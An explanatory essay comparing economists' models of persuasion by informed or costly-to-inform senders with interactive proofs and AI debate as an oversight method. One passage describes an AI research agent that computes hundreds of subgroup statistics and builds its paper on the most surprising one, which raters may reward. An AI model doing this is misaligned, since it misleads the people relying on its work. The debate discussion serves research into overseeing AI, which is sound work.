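# Informed Evidence Holders and Provers Who Must Compute the Truth

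## An advocate who has the evidence and an advocate who must work out the answer

Many decisions are made by someone who knows less than the people trying to influence them. A judge listens to a prosecutor, an investor listens to the officers of a firm that wants to sell its shares, and a homeowner with a broken furnace looks at a salesman's chart of running costs. The last two examples come from the economist Paul Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008). The listener knows that the speakers want a particular decision, but may still learn the truth, because some claims are easy to check or because someone else gains by exposing a false one.

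Two research traditions model this situation. Since about 1980, economists have studied games of persuasion, in which a seller or lawyer holds evidence and chooses how much of it to show. Since 1985, complexity theorists, who study how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem, have worked on interactive proofs, in which a strong but untrusted machine tries to convince a weak one that an answer is right. Debate, introduced in 2018, has two strong machines argue opposite sides in front of the weak one.

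Economics and complexity theory both have results in which advocates who care only about winning still lead the judge to the truth. In the basic economic models the advocate knows the truth when the game starts, whereas in complexity theory the advocate has to compute it. The early complexity theorists gave the advocate unlimited computing power to do so.

### Is 8,051 composite?

A composite number is a product of two smaller whole numbers. Suppose an advocate wants a judge to rule that 8,051 is composite, and the judge will do only one division. If the advocate names 83, the judge divides 8,051 by 83, gets exactly 97, and rules in his favour. She does not need to trust him or know how he found the number.

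The informed advocate already has 83, a factor of 8,051, and only has to decide whether to show it to the judge. The computing advocate is given only 8,051 and has to find a factor. The judge's work is the same in both cases.

Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while. Carl Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls meeting this problem in a school contest around 1960, with a limit of five minutes. He knew he could try every divisor up to the square root of 8,051, about 90, but he suspected there was a neater way. He spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The neater way is to notice that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who tries the primes in order, 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, reaches 83 on the twenty-third division.

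The gap between finding a divisor and checking it widens fast as numbers get longer. Trial division on an n-digit number can run through divisors up to about 10^(n/2), which is a hundred for four digits and ten billion for twenty. The judge still does one long division, whose number of steps grows only as the square of the number of digits. Complexity theorists call a procedure feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Long division runs in polynomial time, but trial division does not.

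Better methods than trial division exist, and they keep improving. By Pomerance's account, factoring a hard 20-digit number was barely possible in 1970, but by 1994 a method he devised had factored a 129-digit number that one 1976 estimate had called safe for 40 quadrillion years. In September 2026 Scientific American reported the record factoring of RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in their *Joint statement … on recent advances in cryptography* that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems affected, so for now any claim about how hard factoring is needs some caution. The example requires only that finding a factor takes more computation than checking one.

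A computer can tell in polynomial time whether a number is prime, but a test of this kind need not find a factor when the number is composite. An advocate who must work out the answer for a very long number may therefore be certain that it is composite and still have no evidence to give a judge who accepts only factors. A similar gap between knowing that an argument has a flaw and being able to point to it causes some of the worst problems in the theory of debate.

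### The economists' advocate

In the economic models, the advocate is the sender and the person who decides is the receiver. The receiver wants to know the state, such as the quality of a furnace or whether a defendant committed the crime. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) sets out a standard version of the game. The sender learns the state and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, then picks an action, which ends the game. The sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, since he wants to sell the furnace whether or not it is any good. The receiver's payoff depends on both her action and the state.

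The restriction on messages makes this a game about evidence. A message is a set of states, which can be as broad as the sender likes but must contain the true state. Suppose furnace quality runs from 1 to 10 and this furnace is a 7. The salesman can show that it is a 7, or that it is at least 5, or he can show nothing, which amounts to sending the whole range from 1 to 10. He cannot show that it is at least 8.

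Evidence of this kind, which is available only when what it shows is true, is called hard evidence. The slip of paper with 83 on it is hard evidence, because a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself. An audited financial statement comes close in practice. "You'll love this furnace" is not hard evidence, because a salesman can say that about any furnace. Economists call such claims cheap talk and study them in separate models.

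Titova and Zhang's sender is informed. He knows the state when the game begins, so he does not have to do anything to learn it. This is a fair simplification for a furnace maker, which has probably tested its product for its own reasons. A receiver who is sure that the sender has the evidence can draw conclusions when he withholds it, and the classic disclosure theorems, by Sanford Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, build on that inference. Milgrom and Roberts later asked, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, what happens when several interested parties compete to influence the same decision maker.

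### The complexity theorists' advocate

Complexity theorists call the advocate a prover and the judge a verifier. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as an exchange of messages in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that some statement is true.

The simplest such exchange is a single message. For many questions, a "yes" answer has a witness, a short piece of data that confirms the answer and is quick to check. For example, 83 is a witness that 8,051, which it divides, is composite. Complexity theorists call this class of questions NP. The definition guarantees that a witness exists whenever the answer is yes, but it does not provide a way to find it.

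A protocol must be complete and sound. Completeness means that a prover can successfully defend a true claim. For example, an advocate who claims that 8,051 is composite can name its factor 83 and win. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim often enough. Since 8,053 is prime, the judge will reject any factor offered by an advocate who calls it composite. Dividing it by 83, for instance, leaves a remainder of 2.

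Many protocols have the verifier make random choices, such as which page of a long argument to check, so both tests become statements about probability. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s below it. A modest gap between c and s is enough, because the verifier can repeat the protocol and take a majority vote. If a protocol gives the right verdict two times in three, the majority of 101 independent runs will be right more than 999 times in 1,000.

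Debate adds a second prover. The honest prover is the one who follows the protocol to argue for the correct answer or expose a wrong one. Both provers want to win, so "honest" describes a prover's position and way of playing rather than character. If Alice always argues "composite" and Bob always argues "not composite", then Alice is the honest prover for 8,051 and Bob is for 8,053. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that an honest prover who follows the protocol succeed with the stated probability whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

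Most questions people want judged lack the exact rules of arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an AI system that drafts a contract. Only human judgement can settle whether a clause means what the client intended, and small mistakes matter, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. To bring such judgement into the mathematics, they use a human-judgement oracle, a black box that takes a question written as a string of bits and returns 0 or 1 in a single step. Asked "Does clause 14 make the tenant pay for repairs?", it might return 1, without giving reasons. Chen and colleagues note that an oracle can also represent an outside database such as the web.

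The verifier must use the oracle sparingly, because each of her queries represents a question to a real person. The provers may query it too, but their queries represent something easier to get: what a trained model already knows or can predict about how people would answer. There are two provers because the most famous theorems about interactive proofs with one prover fail once the computation includes an oracle like this, and theorists got around the problem by setting provers against each other.

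### Why AI developers care

Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed out that this ability declines gradually as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as sorting photographs. They cannot do a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognise a good one. They cannot judge some other answers even with an explanation, because the flaws are too subtle. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the current example of an AI agent that carries out an entire research project in quantitative social science. The resulting paper may look fine even though the agent computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and then built its analysis on the most surprising one, and a rater who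 rewards the paper trains the agent to do the same again.

Irving and colleagues propose debate as a remedy. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a point that the person can settle. The person doesn't have to survey every argument about every destination, because one system's win is the other's loss, which gives each a reason to bring up whatever would defeat the other's case. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the proposal states outright but leaves to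 experiment. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a later research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists debate among the most promising ways to reward the right behaviour in systems whose work people cannot efficiently judge.

An AI debater is much closer to the computing advocate than to the informed one, because nobody gives it the evidence and it must work out the answer itself. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore require that honesty be the best strategy for both debaters, and that it remain so when the debaters have realistic limits on their computing. The second condition is harder to meet. If a lie takes a minute to construct and its refutation takes a year to find, the liar will win in practice, even if a refutation certainly exists.

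Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, observe that theorists of AI oversight mostly credit AI with superior computing power. They argue that its advantage more likely lies in having learned facts about the world that people have not. They point to AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, which they think succeeds on seemingly intractable problems because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature. If they are right, AI debaters resemble the informed advocate in having knowledge that the judge lacks. But a regularity that a network learned in training is not hard evidence, because the judge cannot verify it with a simple check such as division. And a debater who knows many facts still has to work out what they imply for the question being debated.

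Suppose the advocate shows nothing to the judge with her one division. If she knows he is the informed advocate, who wants the verdict "composite" and would have a factor if there were one, she can conclude that the number is prime. If he is the computing advocate, he may have shown nothing only because his five minutes ran out, as they did for Pomerance. The judge's check and the advocate's motive are the same in both cases, but she can safely infer that the number is prime only from the informed advocate's silence. Many of the reassuring results about advocates and judges similarly rely on the honest side having the right fact ready. Which conclusions about truth-finding depend on the honest side having that knowledge without having to compute it?

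## Economic models in which the sender knows the truth at no cost

The best-known result about informed senders is that a seller who can prove the quality of his product gains nothing by keeping quiet about it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each proved a version of it, using what Milgrom called essentially the same argument. Economists call the argument unravelling, because sellers of better products disclose their quality one after another, until a seller with a worse product can no longer hide among them.

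### One seller

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and buyers pay exactly the quality they expect. The seller knows the quality and has a certificate that proves it, which he can show or withhold at no cost. If every seller withheld the certificate, buyers would pay the average, 2.5, so the seller of a 4 does better by showing his. Buyers then know that a product without a certificate is a 1, 2 or 3, and they pay the average, 2, so the seller of a 3 shows his certificate too. That lowers the price without a certificate to 1.5, so the seller of a 2 also shows his. Only the seller of a 1 is left, so buyers pay 1 when they see no certificate, and they learn the quality of every product.

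The buyer can work through these steps in her head, so they need not happen over time. In Grossman's example, the seller has a strong incentive to mislead, since he is a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with him before and never will again. He sells boxes that can hold from 0 to 100 apples, and he may say as little as he likes on the label as long as it is true. A buyer who reads "at least six" concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven", and she concludes that a box with no label is empty.

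Milgrom's proof, applied to the four qualities, skips the steps. Any seller can show his certificate, so no seller gets a price below his true quality. Buyers may not know which product they have, but they are right on average, so the four prices must average 2.5, as the qualities do. Prices of at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 can average 2.5 only if they are exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Milgrom's model has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman shows her and the salesman, expecting this, shows her nothing useful. Milgrom rules it out, arguing that a buyer would not ignore exact proof of something that matters to her purchase.

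The seller has to know that his product is a 4 to prove it, and the buyer has to know that the seller knows to hold his silence against him. Grossman states both requirements in the apple example. A buyer who thought the seller might never have opened the box could not conclude from a missing label that it was empty, even if the seller had in fact counted every apple. Milgrom makes a stronger assumption, which he describes as extreme, that the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests a model in which the buyer cannot tell how many facts the salesman has, and later work on possibly uninformed senders took this approach.

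The seller also needs hard evidence that is cheap to show. Grossman's example is a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers but might have to give the patient four years of medical school before she could appreciate it. He warns that the result fails when disclosure is costly. Suppose that, with the four qualities, showing the certificate costs 0.8. The seller of a 4 still shows it, and so does the seller of a 3, who nets 2.2. The seller of a 2 would net 1.2, which is less than the 1.5 that buyers pay for a product that might be a 1 or a 2. He stays quiet, so buyers can't tell which of the two they have. The 0.8 is only the cost of showing the quality, which the seller still learns for free.

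Grossman shows that a seller who knows his product's quality but cannot prove it can offer a warranty instead. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down. With a full warranty, the seller pays her $6,000 after a breakdown, so she can pay $10,000 however good the car is. If he instead asks $9,300 without a warranty, he gives up $700 and saves the expected cost of the warranty, which is $6,000 times the chance of a breakdown. He gains only if that chance is above about 11.7 per cent, but then the car is worth less than $9,300 on average, so a buyer who works this out refuses. The same holds at any other price, because the seller gains from dropping the warranty only when the buyer would overpay. The buyer doesn't need to know the chance of a breakdown, but her reasoning depends on the seller knowing it. If he didn't know it either, she could infer nothing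 about the car from the missing warranty.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who cannot take in all the evidence. Suppose a salesman has ten test results for a furnace and the buyer will look at only three. In the equilibrium Milgrom describes, the salesman shows the best three, and the buyer assumes that each of the other seven is no better than the worst one she saw. She learns less than he knows, but he does not fool her. The salesman still needs all ten results to pick the best three.

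### Opposed parties

To reason this way, a buyer must know what facts the seller could have shown and in which direction he would like to push her. Milgrom and Roberts tested the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the receiver is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. She assumes the worst that is consistent with what she has seen, so even a single seller tells her everything. But if she does not know which facts exist, or whether a lobbyist would like her estimate to be high or low, she cannot work out what the worst case is.

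Competition can lead even a naive judge to the truth when the parties want opposite things. Suppose a fire did $70,000 of damage to a house, and the judge will award whatever she believes the damage to be. The owner and the insurer both hold the full set of repair invoices. The judge doesn't know how many there are, and she accepts what she sees without drawing conclusions from what is missing. The owner shows her the bills for the two worst rooms, and she arrives at $90,000. The insurer would rather pay $70,000, so it produces the remaining invoices. If she had arrived at $50,000, the owner would have produced them. At $70,000, neither side can gain by showing her anything more.

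*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives the condition that in every state some sender must want that state to be known. Opposed interests ensure that there is such a sender, but not that this sender knows the facts. If only the owner had the invoices, the insurer would have nothing to answer him with, and the award would stay at $90,000. The side that loses by the judge's mistake must have the facts to correct it, and since she can err in either direction, both sides must have them.

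Milgrom and Roberts find that competition also helps a receiver who wants to advance the parties' own welfare. Suppose a mediator wants the largest total benefit for two neighbours. If she is about to choose something worse than she would with full information, at least one neighbour would gain from the better choice and so has a reason to show her what she has missed. When the parties are not opposed and the receiver does not have this aim, competition can fail to help a naive receiver. Two salesmen who both earn a commission on the same furnace will not correct a buyer who overrates it, so she is safe only if she is sceptical.

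This is the economic result closest to AI debate, except that the insurer already had the invoices and only had to show them.

### A judge who can hear only two arguments

The judge in the fire case looks at every invoice she is given, but the listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001) cannot look at all the evidence. This listener is uninformed and hears two informed debaters who hold contradictory positions about the right decision. Glazer and Rubinstein ask which rules of debate give her the best chance of reaching the right conclusion when the debate has to be short.

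Suppose that five facts bear on a decision. Each is independently as likely to favour Alice's side as Bob's, so there are 32 equally likely combinations. The right decision is for the side that more of the facts favour. A debater can show a fact only if it favours their own side, so each fact is hard evidence. The listener has time to look at two facts.

The listener could hear only from Alice. If any two facts were enough to win, Alice would win wrongly in all ten combinations where she has exactly two. The listener does better if she puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and rules for Alice only if Alice shows two facts from the same group. If Alice has three or more facts, at least two must be in the same group, so she always wins when she should. The listener errs in 4 of the 32 cases, those where Alice has exactly two facts and they are in the same group.

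An exchange does better than a speech. Alice opens with one fact and Bob replies with one, and the listener rules by a list that both of them know in advance:

| Alice opens with | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

This rule gives the wrong result in three combinations. Alice wins when she should lose if she has only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4, and she loses when she should win if she has 1, 3 and 5. No rule with one opening and one reply fails in fewer than three combinations.

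The list is in a way arbitrary. Fact 4 defeats Alice if she opened with fact 3 but doesn't help Bob if she opened with fact 1, although it is equally true and relevant in both cases. Glazer and Rubinstein show that in all the best debates in their setting, the force of a fact depends on what it answers. The listener learns from Bob's reply and also from the replies he evidently could not make. People seem to reason in a similar way without any list. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's experiments, subjects were asked how to answer an argument about Bangkok. They found an argument about Manila more persuasive than one about a more distant city, presumably because someone who cites a distant counterexample probably has none nearby.

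The debaters need to know a lot for this to work. Suppose facts 2, 3 and 5 favour Alice, so that she ought to win. If she opens with fact 2, Bob can answer only with 3 or 5, which he doesn't have, and she wins. If she opens with fact 3, Bob answers with fact 4. If she opens with fact 5, he has two good replies. Alice can therefore lose with a true opening, and she avoids this by knowing which side each of the five facts favours, including the ones she can't use. Glazer and Rubinstein limit the listener, much as complexity theorists limit the verifier, but they assume that the debaters already know all the facts.

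### Senders who choose the investigation

Economists have also studied senders who start out as ignorant as the receiver. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's (2011) model, neither side knows the state. The sender chooses an investigation, and the receiver sees both the investigation and its result before she acts. *Bayesian Persuasion* examines when the sender can gain from this even though the receiver is fully rational and knows what he is trying to do.

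Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would convict nobody without an investigation, and the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 after a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" report. Half of those reports are right, which is just enough for the judge, so she convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

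The prosecutor cannot win more than 60 convictions, because the judge will convict a group only if at least half of its members are guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. In general, a rational receiver's beliefs must average out to what she believed at the start. Here the judge ends up 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the probability of guilt she started with. The sender can choose only how to spread the receiver's beliefs around that average.

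This model still relies on free knowledge, even though the prosecutor begins with no idea who is guilty. His investigation clears 40 innocent people and never clears a guilty one, which no real detective could promise, and it costs him nothing. He could have had a perfect investigation for free too, and turned it down only because it would have brought fewer convictions. Any ignorance that remains at the end of the trial is therefore his choice. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) later added a cost proportional to how much uncertainty an investigation is expected to remove, and found that the same method for working out the sender's best choice still applies.

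Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* models several such senders trying to persuade one receiver. They consider three ways to increase competition: having colluding senders act separately, adding senders, and making the senders' interests less aligned. They find that none of these reduces the information revealed, and each tends to increase it.

To see why, suppose the prosecutor orders his usual investigation, and a defence lawyer, who wants acquittals, may order one of his own. The defence lawyer takes the 60 defendants with a "guilty" report and has each investigated perfectly. Thirty turn out to be innocent, and convictions fall from 60 to 30. The prosecutor would do the same to any group of doubtful defendants whom the judge was about to acquit, because some of them would turn out to be guilty. One of the two lawyers gains by settling any case that is still in doubt, so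 in the end no case remains in doubt. Neither lawyer can undo this, because each can add to what the judge knows but not remove any of it.

The result is as strong as the one for opposed parties with invoices, and neither lawyer has to know anything beforehand. But each must be able to establish the truth in any case he chooses, free of charge. If a perfect investigation cost the defence more than an acquittal was worth to it, the prosecutor's 60 convictions would stand, even though nobody had lied.

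### The case for assuming free knowledge

The main argument for the assumption is that without it, economists could not tell whether buyers are uninformed because of the seller's motives or because the seller is uninformed too. A seller may fail to mention a defect because he never found it, because proving anything about it would be expensive, or because he hopes the buyer won't notice. Grossman removes the first two explanations to test whether the third is enough to keep buyers uninformed, and finds that it isn't. Lawmakers often justify compulsory disclosure by saying that sellers hide what they could easily reveal, but Grossman concludes that where disclosure costs nothing, such a law adds nothing to a ban on lying. He asks readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure or warranties are costly.

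The assumption is also roughly true in many disputes and sales. A man selling his car knows whether he has crashed it. A landlord knows whether the back bedroom was damp last winter, and the parties to a contract were usually in the room when they agreed to it. These people learned the facts in everyday life, before they had anyone to persuade. Even if they paid to learn them, the money is already spent and doesn't affect whether they share them now.

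These models fit less well when the facts are numerous or technical. Grossman points out that a house has so many possible defects that a buyer may have no idea what to ask about, and he suggests that this is why disclosure laws tend to be so broad. But the seller can disclose only the defects he knows about. After ten years in the house he will know that the roof leaks, but he may know no more than the buyer about the wiring behind the walls. A large organisation may also hold evidence without knowing where it is. A company in a lawsuit over an old contract may have the decisive email on its own servers, among two million others. Until somebody finds that email, the company cannot show the truth at no cost, as Grossman's seller can.

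## Economic models in which the sender may be uninformed or must pay to learn

Within a few years of the unravelling theorems, economists began to relax the assumption that the sender is always informed at no cost. In some models, information is still free, but the sender has it only with some probability. In others, the sender must work or pay for it.

### A seller who may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to publish information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would move the share price without affecting the earnings themselves. If investors were sure that a manager had a forecast, unravelling would force him to publish it. Dye's explanation is that he may not have one, so investors who hear nothing can't tell whether he is hiding bad news or has no news.

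Suppose, for example, that a seller's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. With probability p the seller has a certificate that proves his quality, and he can show it for free. A seller without a certificate cannot prove that he lacks one.

Let v be the price of a product without a certificate. A seller who has a certificate shows it if his quality is above v and hides it otherwise. Uninformed sellers, who make up 1 − p of the total, also show nothing, and their average quality is 1/2. Informed sellers with a quality below v make up pv of the total, and their average quality is v/2. Buyers pay the average across everyone who shows nothing, so

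v = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pv × v/2] / [(1 − p) + pv].

Multiplying out gives pv² + 2(1 − p)v − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

v* = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

If p is 0.75, v* is 1/3. Out of 100 sellers, 50 show a certificate, 25 hide one and 25 have none. The buyer's reasoning starts out as it does in unravelling. She first expects a quality of 0.5 when she sees no certificate, so sellers with a certificate above 0.5 show it, and her estimate for the rest drops to 0.35. Sellers with certificates between 0.35 and 0.5 then show theirs too, and the estimate drops to 0.334. After that it barely moves. The 25 uninformed sellers cannot leave the silent group however low the price goes, and their average quality of 0.5 keeps the price from falling further.

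| Chance that the seller is informed (p) | Threshold (v*) | Sellers who show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.44 | 80 in 100 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50 in 100 |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 20 in 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 in 100 |

The threshold tends to 1/2 as p approaches 0, because buyers then have almost no reason to be suspicious. It tends slowly to 0 as p approaches 1, which restores full unravelling. Even when 99 sellers in 100 have a certificate, nine of them withhold it, because buyers cannot tell them apart from the one seller who has none.

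Uninformed sellers are underpaid as a result. When p is 0.75, their products are worth 0.5 on average but sell for 0.33, so they subsidise the sellers who are hiding something. Buyers also have to know p, just as a judge who is shown no factor has to know how likely the computing advocate was to find one in time.

### Who loses when nobody proves anything

*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) models two parties of this kind before an arbitrator who decides how much a defendant must pay a plaintiff. Both can submit verifiable evidence, but neither can prove how much they know, so the unravelling argument does not apply. In some equilibria, the arbitrator can still follow the simple rule of starting from a single probability distribution over the possible facts and adjusting it for how well informed each party is likely to be.

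Suppose a homeowner claims that a builder cracked her drains, and the claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, she finds proof nine times in ten. If it is false, the builder finds proof of that five times in ten. In 100 such disputes, 50 claims are true and the homeowner fails to prove 5 of them, while 50 are false and the builder fails to disprove 25. So when neither side shows any evidence, the claim is false in 25 cases out of 30, and the arbitrator should rule for the builder. In effect the homeowner bears the burden of proof, because she is more likely to find proof of a true claim than the builder is to find proof against a false one. The arbitrator then makes 5 mistakes in 100 disputes, and would make 25 if the builder bore the burden.

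Shin's later paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), compares this adversarial procedure with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates the dispute herself. It finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even if the arbitrator is as well informed, on average, as the two parties. In the drains example, an arbitrator who uncovers the truth seven times in ten, midway between the homeowner's nine and the builder's five, has to guess in 30 disputes out of 100 and gets 15 wrong. If she relies on the parties' evidence instead, she makes only 5 mistakes, because she can rule against the better-informed party when it presents no evidence. To do this, she has to know which party is better informed.

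The result also takes the parties' information as given. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, made evidence costly and found that neither regime dominates. In their adversarial regime, the judge relies on the difference between each party's most favourable piece of evidence. Their inquisitor averages everything she collects, which makes her neutral, but the parties start with better information than she does.

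### Two searches for the price of two

In the models of Dye and Shin, what people know depends on chance. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, instead consider people who learn nothing unless they work at it, and nobody else can observe that work. They use the model to explain why courts and governments so often ask people to argue for one side rather than find the truth. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, present a compact version of the model.

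Suppose a town council can raise its library's budget, cut it or leave it alone. A good case for raising it exists with probability α, and a good case for cutting it exists independently with the same probability. If only one case exists, the council wants to act on it. If both or neither exist, it wants to leave the budget alone. Searching for a case costs the searcher K in effort and, if the case exists, turns up hard evidence of it with probability q. A search therefore succeeds with probability x = αq. Let α and q both be 1/2, so x is 1/4, and let K be £3,000.

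The council can recognise evidence, but it cannot write a contract that pays for evidence, because no court could check whether the searcher had delivered any. Anyone can check what happened to the budget, so the council ties the pay to that, but it cannot fine a searcher who fails.

Now suppose the council hires an advocate for raising the budget and pays her w if the budget goes up. If she doesn't search, it won't go up and she gets nothing. If she does, it goes up when she finds evidence and the advocate for cutting finds none, which has probability x(1 − x). She therefore searches if

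x(1 − x)w ≥ K.

The smallest prize that satisfies this is K/[x(1 − x)], or £16,000. She wins it three times in sixteen, so she earns £3,000 on average, which exactly covers her effort. The same contract works for the advocate for cutting, so the council pays £6,000 on average for both searches.

A neutral investigator would cost more. Suppose the council asks one person to look for both cases and offers her £16,000 if the budget changes in either direction. If she looks only for the case for raising it, she wins with probability 1/4 and clears £1,000 after the cost of her effort. If she looks for both, she wins with probability 3/8 and clears nothing. Her second search wins her the prize when the first one found nothing, but it costs her the prize when the first one succeeded, because evidence on both sides leaves the budget where it was. Its net value to her is x(1 − x)w − x²w, so she does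 both searches only if

x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K.

That takes a prize of £24,000, which costs £9,000 on average. If x were 0.4, the prize would have to be £37,500 and the average cost would be £18,000, while two advocates would still cost £6,000. Once x reaches 1/2, no prize is large enough, because a second search is at least as likely to lose the reward as to earn it.

This argument depends on the council being able to pay only for decisions. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends it to contracts that also depend on the information provided. Partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents under these contracts, especially as advocates.

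Beniers and colleagues found a complication when evidence arrives over time. Suppose each advocate can search in two periods, and the advocate for raising the budget finds her evidence in the first. The best her opponent can now achieve is an unchanged budget, which pays him nothing, so he stops looking. To keep him at work, the council has to reward an unchanged budget as well, but then it sometimes pays advocates who have done nothing. With the library's numbers, each advocate ends up with £12,750 more than the cost of their effort.

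The remedy in *Sequential Advocacy* is to have the advocates search in turn, as European governments do when spending ministries propose budgets and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The council can set the second advocate's contract after seeing what the first found. If the first found evidence for raising the budget, the council offers the second £12,000 for keeping the budget unchanged, and if not, £12,000 for a cut. He earns no surplus either way. Searching in turn slows the decision or, if time is short, reduces the amount of searching. Shen (2025) points to another difficulty with consulting experts in sequence when information is costly to acquire. An expert may try to guess what the person consulting her already believes, which distorts her incentive to report truthfully.

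### An adviser who disagrees

Often nobody can offer a prize. Journal editors do not pay referees for each error they find, and the public had no contract with Galileo. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) shows that an adviser may still work hard because he disagrees with the person he is advising. In the basic model, the two want the same outcome but have different opinions about the facts.

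Suppose a town board wants to build a flood wall exactly as high as the next great flood, and the harm from a mistake grows with the square of the difference between the two heights. The board expects a flood of 4 metres and its engineer expects 5, each with a variance of 1. If the engineer puts in effort that costs him c(p), he gets a reading with probability p. The reading is the true height plus a random error that also has a variance of 1, so the board gives it the same weight as its own opinion and builds halfway between the reading and 4 metres.

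Without a reading, the board builds the wall to 4 metres. The engineer thinks this is a metre too low, so he expects a loss of 1² + 1 = 2, the squared shortfall plus the variance. He expects a reading of 5 metres on average, which would lead the board to build to 4.5. A reading would also halve the variance, so his expected loss would fall to 0.5² + 0.5 = 0.75. The reading is therefore worth 1.25 to him. It would be worth only 0.5, the reduction in variance, to an engineer who agreed with the board.

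Che and Kartik call the difference the persuasion motive. The board expects the reading to be about 4 metres and to persuade the engineer of its view. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove a general version in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Roughly, when two people start from different beliefs, each expects better evidence to move the other's belief closer to their own.

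The engineer sees the reading in private and can withhold it but not falsify it. Suppose the board thinks there was an even chance that he got a reading. If he reports none, it suspects him of hiding a low one and builds only about 3.85 metres. In equilibrium he does hide readings between about 1.7 and 3.7 metres. He shows anything lower, because a reading that low persuades him too that the wall should be lower. The board's suspicion gives him another reason to get a reading he can show, and raises the value of the reading to him to at least 1.56.

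An adviser who disagrees therefore works harder but shows less of what he finds. Che and Kartik prove that the board should choose an adviser who disagrees with it at least slightly, because for small disagreements the extra effort outweighs the loss from hidden readings. If effort were fixed, the board would do best with an adviser who shared its opinion. They also find that letting the adviser make the decision can reduce his effort, because he no longer has anyone to persuade.

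All this depends on a difference of opinion. An engineer who shares the board's forecast but likes high walls does not expect a reading to move the board in his direction, so he has no persuasion motive. Most salesmen and litigants are like him, since they want the same thing whatever the facts are.

### When a second search replaces the first

Suppose a plaintiff claims £96,000. The arbitrator thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and she will award £96,000 times the probability that it is true. The plaintiff can spend £25,000 × e² to have a probability e of finding conclusive evidence of whether the claim is true.

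If she had to reveal whatever she found, she would not search. The evidence would be equally likely to raise her award to £96,000 or lower it to nothing, so on average she would get the same £48,000 as without it. Xu and Suen make this argument in general form in *Investment in Concealable Information* (2012). Matthews and Postlewaite had already shown in 1985 that a law requiring sellers to publish their test results can stop them from testing. Shavell concluded in 1994 that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable but requiring buyers to disclose may not be, because a buyer who has to share what she learns has less reason to learn it.

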